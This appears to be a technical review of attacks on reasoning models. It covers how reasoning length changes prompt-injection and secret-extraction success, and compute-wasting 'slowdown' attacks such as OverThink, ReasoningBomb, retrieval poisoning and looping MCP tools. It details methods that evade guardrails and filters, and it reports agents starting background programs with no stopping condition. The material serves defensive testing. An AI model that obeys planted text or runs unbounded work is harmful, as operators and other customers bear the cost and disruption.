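Current models may give attackers more room for think-less attacks. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning on tasks it treats as simple, so an attacker might try to make a request look simple. An operator can accidentally create the same weakness by lowering the effort level to save money without repeating the security tests. But a think-less attack leaves an unusually low token count, which an operator can monitor even when the provider hides the reasoning trace.

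### Attackers who can read the trace

Wu and colleagues point out that the OpenAI results also assume the attacker sees only the final answer. When they judged the reasoning trace itself, more reasoning made the models look much less safe. The share of R1-Qwen-14B's traces that were free of the content the attacker wanted fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to less than 20% with 16,000.

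The same model's score fell by about 60% on prompt extraction, and the models' scores fell by 20–40% on harmful requests. Judging the final answer in the same kinds of test had shown improvement or no change. A model can write down a secret while considering whether to reveal it, correctly decide not to, and give a safe answer, but anyone who can read the trace still learns the secret.

Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a simple probability bound. Suppose that every token has at least a probability p of being one the attacker wants, whatever came before it. The chance that at least one such token appears in a trace of L tokens is then at least

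1 − (1 − p)^L

Even if the risk at each token, p, is only 0.0001, this gives a total risk of 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000.

Part of this argument is certain. Extending a trace can't remove anything already in it, so the chance of exposure can never fall as the same trace gets longer. The steep rise towards 100%, however, depends on p staying above some fixed level, and there is little reason to expect that. The danger may be greatest when the model first considers the attacker's text, then fade once it has decided to ignore it and moved on to the task. The table compares a constant risk with one that starts at the same level but halves every 1,000 tokens:

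| Reasoning tokens | Exposure with constant risk | Exposure with halving risk |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| 16,000 | 79.8% | 13.4% |

With the halving risk, exposure never goes much above 13%, however long the trace. The risk could also rise, for example if the model runs out of useful work and returns to the attacker's text. The experiment may have encouraged this, because the researchers made models that tried to stop keep reasoning. A model that reasons for 16,000 tokens without being made to, on a problem that needs them, might expose less.

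The measured decline doesn't fit a constant risk very well either. R1-Qwen-14B failed on about 10% of requests within 100 tokens. If the risk per token had stayed constant, only about one trace in 20 million would have reached 16,000 tokens without a failure. The test also counts content that appears in the trace for any reason, so a model fails even if it works out the answer to a planted question and then discards it. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why long traces expose more than for predicting how much more.

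Whether any of this matters depends on what the attacker wants:

| Attacker's aim | Does a visible trace help? |
| --- | --- |
| Change the final answer by prompt injection | Usually not, because a planted instruction that appears only in the trace has had no effect |
| Extract a secret from the model's instructions | Yes, because the attacker can copy it from the trace |
| Obtain harmful instructions | Yes, because the trace may contain the details that the answer leaves out |

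The operator of an open model can choose whether to show users its reasoning traces. If the model's instructions contain passwords or private data, hiding the traces reduces the risk of a leak, but leaving the secrets out of the instructions removes it.

A hidden reasoning trace can still leak. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Each model did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The rate is low, but someone who wants a single secret may need only one success.

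An attacker may also be able to cause harm through a trace without seeing it. Many models can now call tools while they reason, so a planted instruction can trigger an action before the model writes its answer. Wu and colleagues used 750 examples to measure how often models avoided unsafe tool calls during reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided them 100% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000.

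This result is preliminary because the models had no real tools. The researchers told them to write tool calls in a certain format and counted the calls in the trace. A model trained to use tools might behave differently, and an agent's software can block a dangerous call before it runs. But the experiment identifies a weakness in tests that grade only the final answer, because a model can send an email it shouldn't and then give an answer that looks safe.

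### Claude models with thinking on and off

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that developers have since replaced. For newer models, the best public comparisons are in Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models. Several cards from 2026 give prompt injection results with "thinking", Anthropic's term for reasoning, on and off.

Press coverage has highlighted cases where a model seemed safer with thinking off. After Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that, with safeguards on, attacks on the model in a web browser succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and never without it. The test made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments, so 0.5% is about six successes in 1,290 attempts. A difference that small is weak evidence about the effect of thinking, especially if several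 of the successes came from the same environment.

The difference without safeguards is much larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, again includes Opus 4.8 for comparison. Attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without it. At least one attack succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments with thinking and in 60 without. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if thinking made no difference, so VentureBeat was right that this model did worse with thinking in this test.

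The gap appears only when the safeguards are off, so they don't explain it. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, auto mode, uses one component to check incoming material for planted instructions and another to block dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, one attack in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, both with and without thinking.

The browser results also don't carry over to other uses. In Anthropic's coding tests, thinking lowered the success rate of attacks on the same model from 17.4% to 7.0%. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded against six models without safeguards. The figures for the first three models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and the rest come from the Opus 5 card.

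| Model | Coding, on / off | Computer use, on / off | Browser, on / off |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% / 31.6% | 41.8% / 19.0% | 20.5% / 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.7% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 6.4% / 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0% / 17.4% | 7.1% / 6.2% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% / 0.3% | 2.3% / 6.0% | 0.9% / 1.0% |
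| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% / 0.4% | 0.5% / 0.4% | 3.7% / 4.3% |

Anthropic changed the tests between the two cards, so only the two figures within each cell are directly comparable. Before rounding, attacks succeeded less often with thinking in nine of the 18 cells, more often in eight, and equally often in one. Many of the differences are too small to mean anything. Among the large ones, thinking sometimes lowered the attack success rate and sometimes raised it, in some cases for the same model.

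VentureBeat's earlier report on Opus 4.6 contrasted the model's perfect score in coding with a 17.8% attack success rate in computer use "with extended thinking enabled". The computer-use rate was higher with thinking off, at 20.0%, so thinking doesn't explain the contrast. The coding and computer-use results differed because the tests used different tasks and attackers.

Opus 4.6 did worse with thinking on one benchmark, which the security testing company Gray Swan ran for Anthropic. Attackers who had 100 attempts at a scenario succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking and 14.8% without it. Anthropic couldn't examine the cause because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses. The benchmark had only 19 scenarios, and the pattern didn't recur in Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic says that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust, but in the same system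 card's browser tests, both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with thinking.

How the attackers prepared could explain some of the larger gaps. In the coding tests in the Opus 5 card, Gray Swan's automated attacker practised on older models, then applied what it had learned to newer ones. In the computer-use tests, it practised on the test cases themselves. In the browser tests, professional attackers wrote the planted text. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these attackers prepared separate attacks for models with thinking on and off.

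If the testers refined their attacks mainly against models that were thinking, those attacks would work best in that mode. Switching thinking off would then look safer than it was, and the advantage could vanish once attackers adapted. The reverse could be true of the coding results. To find out, testers would have to prepare one set of attacks against each mode and then try both sets on both modes. If a model resists both sets better with thinking off, the difference comes from the model. If each set works best in the mode it was prepared for, the difference comes from how the attacks were adapted.

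The choice of model and safeguards usually affected attackers' success much more than thinking did. Switching thinking off cut attackers' success rate against Opus 4.8 in the browser by a little under half, while auto mode cut it by more than 99%. With thinking on and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. On another outside benchmark, where all the models used thinking, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

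Customers who build directly on a model may not get the safeguards that produced the best published figures. VentureBeat notes that the low attack success rates for Opus 4.8 in the browser apply to Anthropic's own products, and that the API doesn't include those protections. Operators who use the API should plan around the figures without safeguards unless they add their own.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that resistance to prompt injection has continued to improve. Comparing models with reasoning on and off is becoming less useful for choosing settings, because operators can't switch reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. For these models, they need to compare effort levels instead.

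### Comparing effort levels under attack

An operator can run a small version of these experiments safely by planting a harmless instruction, such as a request to include a particular word, in documents like those the model normally reads. The test should keep everything except the effort level the same:

1. Write down what the model should do in each case. Keep cases with a clear rule separate from those where reasonable people would disagree.
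2. Run the same attacks several times at each effort level, and record the reasoning tokens as well as the result.
3. Let testers improve their attacks against each level separately, then try every attack at every level.
4. Grade the final answers, the tool calls and any trace that users can see as three separate results.
5. Repeat the test with the safeguards that the finished service will use.

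The token counts help explain the result. If successful attacks have much shorter traces than failed ones at the same effort level, the attack may work by reducing reasoning. The operator can check this by running the attack at a level where the model always reasons. If it still succeeds after a trace of normal length, raising the effort level is unlikely to be enough to stop it.

When attacks rarely succeed, comparing reasoning effort levels takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 4% to 2%, a tester needs about 1,100 independent attempts at each effort level. Ten attempts on the same document provide less information than ten attempts on different documents, because an attack that works once on a document will often work again. A test with 20 documents can therefore reveal a serious weakness, but it can't show that one effort level is slightly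 safer than another.

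## Testing requests built to waste compute

A slowdown attack can leave the answer correct, so researchers measure it by the extra output it causes. They have reported attacks that multiply a model's output by between 1.3 and 46. These factors vary partly because studies use different baselines, so each factor should be reported with its baseline.

### Attackers and the access they need

An attacker on a flat-rate or free plan needs only an account and an open model on which to develop the prompts. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker sends permitted questions at a permitted rate and opens more accounts to get around per-account limits. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $40 per million output tokens, a 19,000-token response costs 76 cents, so a $200 subscription would cover about 260 of them, and any more would cost the attacker nothing extra. An attacker who pays by the token has no such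 advantage, because their bill rises with the compute they waste.

An attacker can plant text without having an account with the victim. In Kumar and colleagues' OverThink attack, the attacker edits something that an application will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. To check that the text works, the attacker needs to be able to query the target model or a similar one.

A supplier can tamper with a model before the operator installs it. Gu and colleagues list poisoned training data and altered weights among the ways to deliver a slowdown attack. The weight changes include flipped bits that affect when a model produces its end marker. Changing a model's behavior may take little training, since Fan and colleagues lengthened a small model's answers with just 50 examples. This risk falls mainly on operators who run downloaded models. If the model reasons too long only when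 it receives a particular phrase, ordinary tests won't reveal the tampering.

A competitor, an extortionist or a vandal could have a motive for any of these attacks, even though the extra tokens are worth nothing to them.

### From hash tables to sponge examples

Long before language models, attackers exploited differences in how much computation inputs require. In 2003 Crosby and Wallach described algorithmic-complexity attacks, in which an input of ordinary size triggers a program's slowest behaviour. Many programs store items in a hash table, which normally takes about one step per item. If an attacker supplies 10,000 items that all land in the same slot, the program has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. That takes about 50 million comparisons instead of roughly 10,000 steps.

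Gu and colleagues describe slowdown attacks as the same idea applied to neural networks whose workload depends on the input. A programmer can work out a hash table's worst case from its code, but nobody can work out a reasoning model's worst case from its weights. Published factors therefore reflect only the worst inputs researchers have found, and worse ones may exist.

Shumailov and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks in 2020 with sponge examples, inputs designed to use up energy and time. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these raised energy use and latency by up to 6,000 times in real translation services. Sponge examples weren't designed to keep the output correct. Later attacks on language models suppressed the end marker so that the model kept writing, which tended to produce long, incoherent text that a user would notice. With reasoning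 models, attackers can avoid this problem because the extra text can go into a hidden trace while the answer still looks normal.

### OverThink: planted side problems

OverThink's planted text gives the model a laborious side problem and a plausible reason to solve it before answering. Kumar and colleagues wrote a generic version that fits any page and another tailored to the subject of one page. They tested the generic text on nine models, using 100 questions from each of two factual datasets and 150 mystery and logic problems.

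The largest increase came from OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages:

| Task for o1 | Reasoning tokens, clean text | With planted text | Tokens added | Factor | Accuracy |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46 | 100% → 100% |
| FreshQA (facts that may change) | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13 | 91% → 95% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6 | 74% → 72% |
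| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10 | 34% → 30% |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6 | 56% → 64% |

The factor ranges from 6 to 46, but the planted problem adds roughly the same number of tokens every time. The factor reaches 46 on SQuAD because o1 normally needs only 160 reasoning tokens to answer a question from that dataset. The number of added tokens is more useful for budgeting. At $10 per million, 7,280 tokens cost 7.3 cents, and the planted text that caused them was about 330 tokens long.

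Accuracy on the factual questions mostly held steady. The attack slightly lowered accuracy on the mystery and logic problems. For eight of the models, accuracy fell in 19 of 24 comparisons and rose in five, with an average change of about −3 percentage points. Each comparison used only about 50 problems, so a drop for a single model is weak evidence, but the overall pattern suggests that the side problem sometimes interfered with the real one.

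Lower effort levels reduced reasoning token use but did not prevent the attack. The attack raised o1's reasoning from 345 tokens to 4,940 at low effort, and from 806 to 10,176 at high effort. An attacked request at low effort therefore used about six times as many reasoning tokens as a normal request at high effort.

The planted text also worked on models it wasn't developed for. Text refined against o1 raised DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than text refined against DeepSeek-R1 itself. Text refined against o1-mini raised o1's reasoning only 2.9-fold, so an attacker can't count on a similar model being a good substitute for the target.

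Kumar and colleagues report that attacked requests used more reasoning tokens on a newer model, rising from 1,710 on Claude 3.7 to 3,900 on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, the reasoning costs 19.5 cents per request. These totals include reasoning the models would have done without the attack, so part of the rise could come from newer models reasoning more on every question.

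### Why tedious problems take longest

The finding that Sudoku puzzles take more reasoning than olympiad mathematics comes from a wider comparison, which Kumar and colleagues used to choose a side problem:

| Problem type | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of three models |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Planning with uncertain outcomes | 13,331 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
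| ARC (visual pattern puzzles) | 14,170 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
| 2024 Mathematical Olympiad | 6,259 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (everyday trick questions) | 1,645 | 3,646 | 2,030 |

The order of the averages fits the researchers' explanation that small, checkable steps prolong reasoning. A Sudoku grid has dozens of entries to check, while an olympiad proof may depend on finding one idea. But the researchers didn't vary the number of steps within one kind of problem, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The gap also differs by model. On Sudoku, o1 used more than three times as many tokens as on the olympiad problems, but DeepSeek-R1 used only about a third more.

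An overly elaborate planted problem can shorten a model's reasoning. In one trace, the model treated the problem as too long, assumed a result and moved on. A filter for difficult questions would therefore miss many that use a lot of compute, and a stress test with only difficult questions would underestimate compute use.

### How filtering and paraphrasing fared

None of the three guardrail products that Kumar and colleagues tried flagged the planted text. Such products are designed to detect harmful requests and known forms of prompt injection, and a planning exercise resembles neither. The researchers then tested two ways of cleaning retrieved text before the reasoning model reads it: filtering, in which GPT-4o kept only the material relevant to the user's question, and paraphrasing, in which a model rewrote everything.

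| Defence | Planted text | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed completely against the generic text. The model still reasoned at length, and its answers dealt only with the planted problem. The filter had apparently kept the problem and removed the story the user was asking about. Against the tailored text, filtering removed the extra reasoning but also much of what the model needed to answer. Kumar and colleagues had tied the planted problem to important facts on the page so that filtering would have this effect.

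The paper concludes that these defences are largely ineffective, which is too harsh on paraphrasing. Paraphrasing the page brought reasoning down to half the normal level for the generic text and to one and a half times normal for the tailored text. The loss of accuracy is hard to judge. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests a very small sample, and the figures show accuracy rising from 60% to 100% under an attack, which is unlikely to be a real effect. An operator would have to measure the loss on a larger set of its own documents.

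### ReasoningBomb: short prompts from a trained attacker

Liu and colleagues studied direct attacks by subscribers. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. They then sent the puzzles to ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With puzzles of up to 256 tokens, the eight reasoning models in the group averaged 19,263 reasoning tokens per prompt, ranging from 6,671 for GPT-5 to 28,393 for Nemotron 3 Nano. The commercial models received only a tenth of the puzzles, to limit the load on real services.

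The paper's headline comparison is 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries. That baseline is the average of two question sets that differ nearly fourfold in length. Separate comparisons are more informative:

| Prompts | Average output tokens, ten models | ReasoningBomb's output as a multiple |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1,158 | 16.2 |
| SimpleBench | 4,267 | 4.4 |
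| OverThink's generic text | 7,928 | 2.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 11,926 | 1.6 |
| Puzzles from Qwen3-8B without attack training | 13,904 | 1.35 |
| ReasoningBomb, up to 256 tokens | 18,759 | 1 |

Pasting in competition problems achieves 64% of ReasoningBomb's effect, and asking a model that wasn't trained for the attack to write puzzles achieves 74%. Training made the attack stronger, but any user can get most of the effect without it, and providers can't ban difficult mathematics to prevent this.

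Each team found the other's attack weaker than its own. Liu and colleagues found that OverThink produced less than half as much output as ReasoningBomb on average, although OverThink did better on GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2. When Kumar and colleagues tested both attacks on o1, ReasoningBomb increased reasoning by only about 12%, while OverThink raised it 14.6-fold. The results probably differ because Kumar and colleagues tested attacks that arrive in documents alongside a user's question, where a model can easily ignore a puzzle unrelated to the question. An operator should therefore test direct requests and retrieved documents separately, because resistance to attacks in one is weak evidence of resistance in the other.

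### Whether an attack must be short, natural and cheap to develop

Liu and colleagues argue that any practical attack of this kind must use a short prompt, contain natural-looking text, and come from a development method that doesn't slow down as the attack improves. They present proofs of all three. If they are right, an operator could concentrate on short, fluent prompts and worry less about long documents.

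The case for short prompts rests on a ratio:

amplification = (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / input tokens

If an attack always reaches the provider's output limit, then amplification equals the limit divided by the input length, so a shorter prompt gives a higher ratio. But a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a higher cost. In the paper's own cost model, with constants a and b,

cost = a × input + b × (input × output + output²)

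When the output is fixed at the limit, a longer input takes more compute. The proof applies a result that holds only for prompts of equal length to prompts of different lengths. With an output limit of 32,000 tokens, a 60-token prompt has an amplification of 533 and a 1,355-token prompt has one of 24, yet the longer prompt makes the model process 4% more tokens in total.

The argument does hold for a provider that lets a model fill its whole context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, because a shorter prompt leaves more room for output. But in a 128,000-token window, cutting the prompt from 1,355 tokens to 60 increases the possible output by only 1%.

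OverThink shows why the ratio is a poor guide. On FreshQA, o1 read about 7,600 tokens of retrieved text and generated about 7,200, so amplification by this definition was slightly below 1. The operator still paid for nearly 13 times as much reasoning as usual. The attacker wrote only a few hundred of the input tokens and paid for none of them. Liu and colleagues write that OverThink fails the test of shortness, but they mark it as passing in their summary table. Shortness helps an attacker who has to pay for input or faces a limit on its length. It matters much less to a subscriber whose plan counts messages, or to someone who plants text in a page that is already long.

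There is better evidence that natural-looking text helps an attack, at least where an operator screens for strange inputs. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for improbable text with GPT-4o as a judge of suspicious prompts. Together they caught every prompt from two earlier attacks, one that produces gibberish and one that produces very long instructions, but only 10% of OverThink's prompts and 0.2% of ReasoningBomb's. Adding a second judge, which read the first 2,000 tokens of each response, raised detection of ReasoningBomb to only 1.6%. The detection rate was also 1.6% for prompts from the untrained model, so natural language seems to be enough to avoid detection without special training. These checks examined one exchange at a time and didn't count tokens per account. An account that repeatedly uses 19,000 tokens on a short prompt would stand out in such a count, however natural its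 questions looked.

An attacker who tests each prompt by running the target model has to wait longer as the prompts get better. In an example from ReasoningBomb, the wait rose from 23 seconds to 191 over seven prompts of increasing strength. ReasoningBomb avoids this wait by predicting the length of a trace from the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. The prediction takes a fraction of a millisecond, which is a large advantage for training an attacker model, but smaller searches don't need it. Wang and colleagues used about 60 test requests per target, which would take just over three hours even at 191 seconds each.

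These properties help one kind of attacker, a subscriber who wants a steady supply of new prompts that get past content filters. An operator who tested only attacks with these properties would leave out those that arrive in long documents.

### Requests that contradict themselves

Reasoning models often write more when a question lacks a necessary fact. Wang and colleagues triggered this effect automatically by recombining the facts and questions of ordinary mathematics problems until they no longer fitted together. They tested four models on these problems and compared the results with those for the original problems and for problems that lacked a fact.

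Their headline figure, a 26-fold increase, is for DeepSeek-R1's longest responses on one set of problems, which rose from 467 tokens to 12,206. The average on that set rose almost as much, from 355 to 8,817, while removing a fact raised it to only 4,323. Other models were far less affected. OpenAI's o3 wrote about four times as much as usual on the same set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only 1.3 times as much on simple arithmetic. When Wang and colleagues developed the problems on a small open model and sent them to the four targets, average output on the arithmetic set rose by factors of 2.3 to 8.1.

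These requests contain no planted puzzle and no instruction. A faulty template that attaches one customer's question to another's record would produce the same kind of mismatch, and a provider couldn't tell from the token count whether it was deliberate.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, moved contradictions into retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents for passages similar to the user's question and give the best matches to the model. A planted passage has to rank among those matches before it can do anything. The researchers wrote one passage for each question, close enough to the question to be retrieved but with claims that can't all be true. They then asked five commercial models 200 questions from each of two sets. These are the results for one set, HotpotQA:

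| Model | Reasoning tokens, clean documents | With one planted passage | Factor | Accuracy |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 21 | 50% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 7 | 57% → 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 25 | 54% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10 | 50% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 8 | 72% → 81% |

Accuracy rose for every model on both sets. The planted passages probably supplied relevant facts that the normal search had missed, since the researchers wrote them to match the questions closely. An operator who judged documents by whether they improved the answers would therefore keep the planted ones. At $10 per million tokens, each attacked question on Qwen-Plus would cost 56 cents, compared with 2 cents normally.

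Zhang and colleagues wrote each passage for a known question, but an attacker would have to guess what people will ask. The attack is therefore more likely to work on common questions than on unusual ones. A support assistant that answers from a public wiki would be more exposed than one that searches documents only staff can edit.

### When added cost becomes an outage

Suppose that a share s of requests each cost m times as much as an ordinary request. Their share of all compute is

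sm / (sm + 1 − s)

In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, 10% of the traffic took 64.3% of the computing time. Solving for m gives about 16, which seems to conflict with the 6-to-7-fold increase in the same paper. At m = 7, the formula gives only 44%. The difference comes from the ordinary traffic. The simulation used only SimpleQA questions, which are short, and against those ReasoningBomb's prompts produce 16.2 times as much output. The same attack would take a much smaller share of a service whose customers already ask hard questions:

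| Ordinary traffic | m | Compute taken by 10% attack traffic |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Short factual questions | 16.2 | 64% |
| Average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench | 7 | 44% |
| SimpleBench | 4.4 | 33% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.6 | 15% |

Output limits also changed the result. Lower limits cut off the attack's responses while leaving most short answers alone:

| Output limit, tokens | Compute taken by 10% attack traffic | Implied m | Fall in ordinary requests served |
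| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 4,096 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 28.5% |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 34.1% |
| 16,384 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 44.7% |
| 32,768 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 49.8% |

These figures come from a very simple simulation of a service, in which a single machine with eight chips handled one request at a time, in order of arrival. Every long request therefore blocked all the requests behind it. Commercial services usually process many requests together, so a long one doesn't stop all the others. The simulation also used only 100 ordinary questions and ten attack prompts. If the machine was always busy, ordinary throughput at the highest limit should have fallen by 64%, but it fell by 50%. In such a small sample, chance differences in length could explain a gap that large.

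Gu and colleagues argue that a factor measured on a model can't show whether the whole system will fail. Spare capacity is the easiest of their conditions to calculate. If attack requests replace a share s of ordinary ones, and each takes m times as much work, total work is multiplied by 1 − s + sm. With s = 10% and m = 16, total work is 2.5 times its normal level. A service that normally uses less than 40% of its capacity can absorb this, but a busier one will have a growing backlog. With m = 3.4, as under the lowest output limit, a service can absorb the same share of attack requests if it normally uses up to about 81% of its capacity.

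Queues cause delays well before capacity runs out. For a server that handles one request at a time, with requests arriving at random, the average wait is

W = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared processing times, and ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. Squaring gives long requests a disproportionate effect. If ordinary requests take 7 seconds each and keep the server busy half the time, the average wait is 3.5 seconds. Now let 1% of requests take 16 times as long. The server is still idle more than 40% of the time, but the average wait rises to 14.6 seconds. An operator who watches only average utilisation could miss an attack that users already notice.

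Existing caps help only if they limit the compute-heavy work itself. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a stage that uses a lot of compute from limits on the results that leave it. An instruction to answer in one sentence limits only the result, because the model can still reason for 30,000 tokens before writing that sentence. A limit on total output also covers the reasoning.

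The effect also depends on how much of a task's time is spent on reasoning. If reasoning takes 20% of the time, a tenfold increase in reasoning time makes the whole task 2.8 times as long. If it takes 90%, the task takes 9.1 times as long. An overnight job may have hours to spare, but Gu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that detects a pedestrian a second too late to act.

The last condition is how the service handles a late response. A service that switches to a faster model after a timeout may stay up but lose some quality. One that retries automatically can increase the load, because it sends the same compute-heavy request again, possibly while the first is still running.

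An operator can combine these conditions into one figure, the share of attack traffic that would exhaust capacity:

s = (1/u − 1) / (m − 1)

Here u is the fraction of capacity that ordinary traffic uses. With m = 16, the answer is 6.7% at u = 50% and 1.7% at u = 80%. Estimating m doesn't require attack prompts. Public competition problems are a reasonable substitute because they came close to ReasoningBomb, and documents with an unrelated exercise pasted in can show whether the model spends reasoning on side problems. The operator should run both in a test environment with a spending limit, and compare them with the service's own traffic instead of a benchmark.

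### Real cases

No one appears to have published a confirmed case of a slowdown attack on a commercial reasoning service. DeepSeek said in 2025 that "large-scale malicious attacks" had hit its service, but didn't attribute them to long reasoning. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, lists "Unbounded Consumption" among its top ten risks for 2025. This shows that the industry takes the risk seriously, but not that anyone has exploited it in this way.

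The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Users may notice nothing, and a provider may record the extra tokens as ordinary demand from hard questions. Companies also have little reason to publish an unexplained bill. Researchers kept their tests on commercial models small to avoid disrupting them. These tests showed that single requests can be made to use much more compute, but the evidence that this slows service for other customers comes from simulation.

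## Testing agents for loops and runaway tool use

An agent can waste far more computation than a single model request because it calls its model repeatedly. After each tool call, the agent's software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which generates the next step. Limiting the length of each reply doesn't limit how many replies the model writes or how much earlier text it processes before each one.

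### How the cost of a task grows

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input of an agent that makes N model calls. If the first call reads P tokens and each step adds another T, the calls together read

N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

With P and T both at 2,000, an agent reads 110,000 tokens over 10 calls and 1.64 million over 40, which is about 15 times as many tokens for four times as many calls.

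Caching lowers the price of re-reading but doesn't eliminate it. The table uses GPT-6.2 Astra's input price of $8 per million tokens and assumes that cached text costs a tenth of that. It excludes output costs.

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.88 | $0.23 |
| 40 | 1.64 million | $13.12 | $1.89 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $80.80 | $9.52 |

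Caching cuts the input bill for 40 steps by 86%, but the bill with caching is still eight times as high for 40 steps as for 10. After 21 steps, re-reading old text costs more in total than reading new text, even at the discount. Providers also delete the stored copy after a period without use, which ends the discount, so a slow tool can make the next model call more expensive.

### Waste that nobody intended

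Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on tokens in one weekend while writing code with Claude (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). He blamed the choice of model, the agent's mistakes and conversations that drifted while he kept approving more work. He had no spending limit, and his account refilled automatically in $1,000 steps. The article doesn't describe a technical loop, so software that looks for repeated tool calls would probably have missed the problem, but a spending alert would have caught it.

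Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a more expensive case that did involve a loop. An agent that a financial company used to correct its accounts encountered a corrupted value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and disrupted live transactions, with no attacker involved. Churchill attributes the account to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's security business. Pogorelec (2026) also covered the report in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

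The average call in that case cost about $3.30, enough to read more than 400,000 tokens at $8 per million. The calls therefore probably either carried very long histories or used other paid services. An operator who tracks only model tokens could miss the cost of those services.

Agents can also leave work running after a task ends. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord. Some fell into long conversational loops, and some responded to harmless requests by starting background programs that had no stopping condition. Limiting the agent's tokens wouldn't necessarily stop such a program.

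### Tools that prolong the work

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The model reads a tool's description to decide whether to use it, then reads whatever the tool returns. Someone who controls the description or the output can influence the agent's next step.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary tools so that they returned the real result only after the agent had made a series of calls, each containing a long filler list. They tested six models on 464 requests in a simulated environment, with one tool per request. Depending on the model and the set of requests, average output was 87 to 1,298 tokens with the ordinary tools and 57,255 to 90,298 with the altered ones.

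An automated search had refined the wording of these tools. A handwritten version produced about two-thirds as much output, though it worked less reliably. Zhou and colleagues also ran ordinary requests on the same eight chips during the attack, and throughput for those requests fell by about half. This is stronger evidence of harm to other customers than results from a simulated queue, although a larger service would have more spare capacity.

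An attacker can also create a loop from several simple tools. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 tools that prompted the agent to repeat checks, return to an earlier stage or take on side tasks. They added these to a coding agent's 44 normal tools and tested five models on seven programming problems. Average token use rose by a factor of 5.5 to 142, and some runs exhausted their budgets without producing anything.

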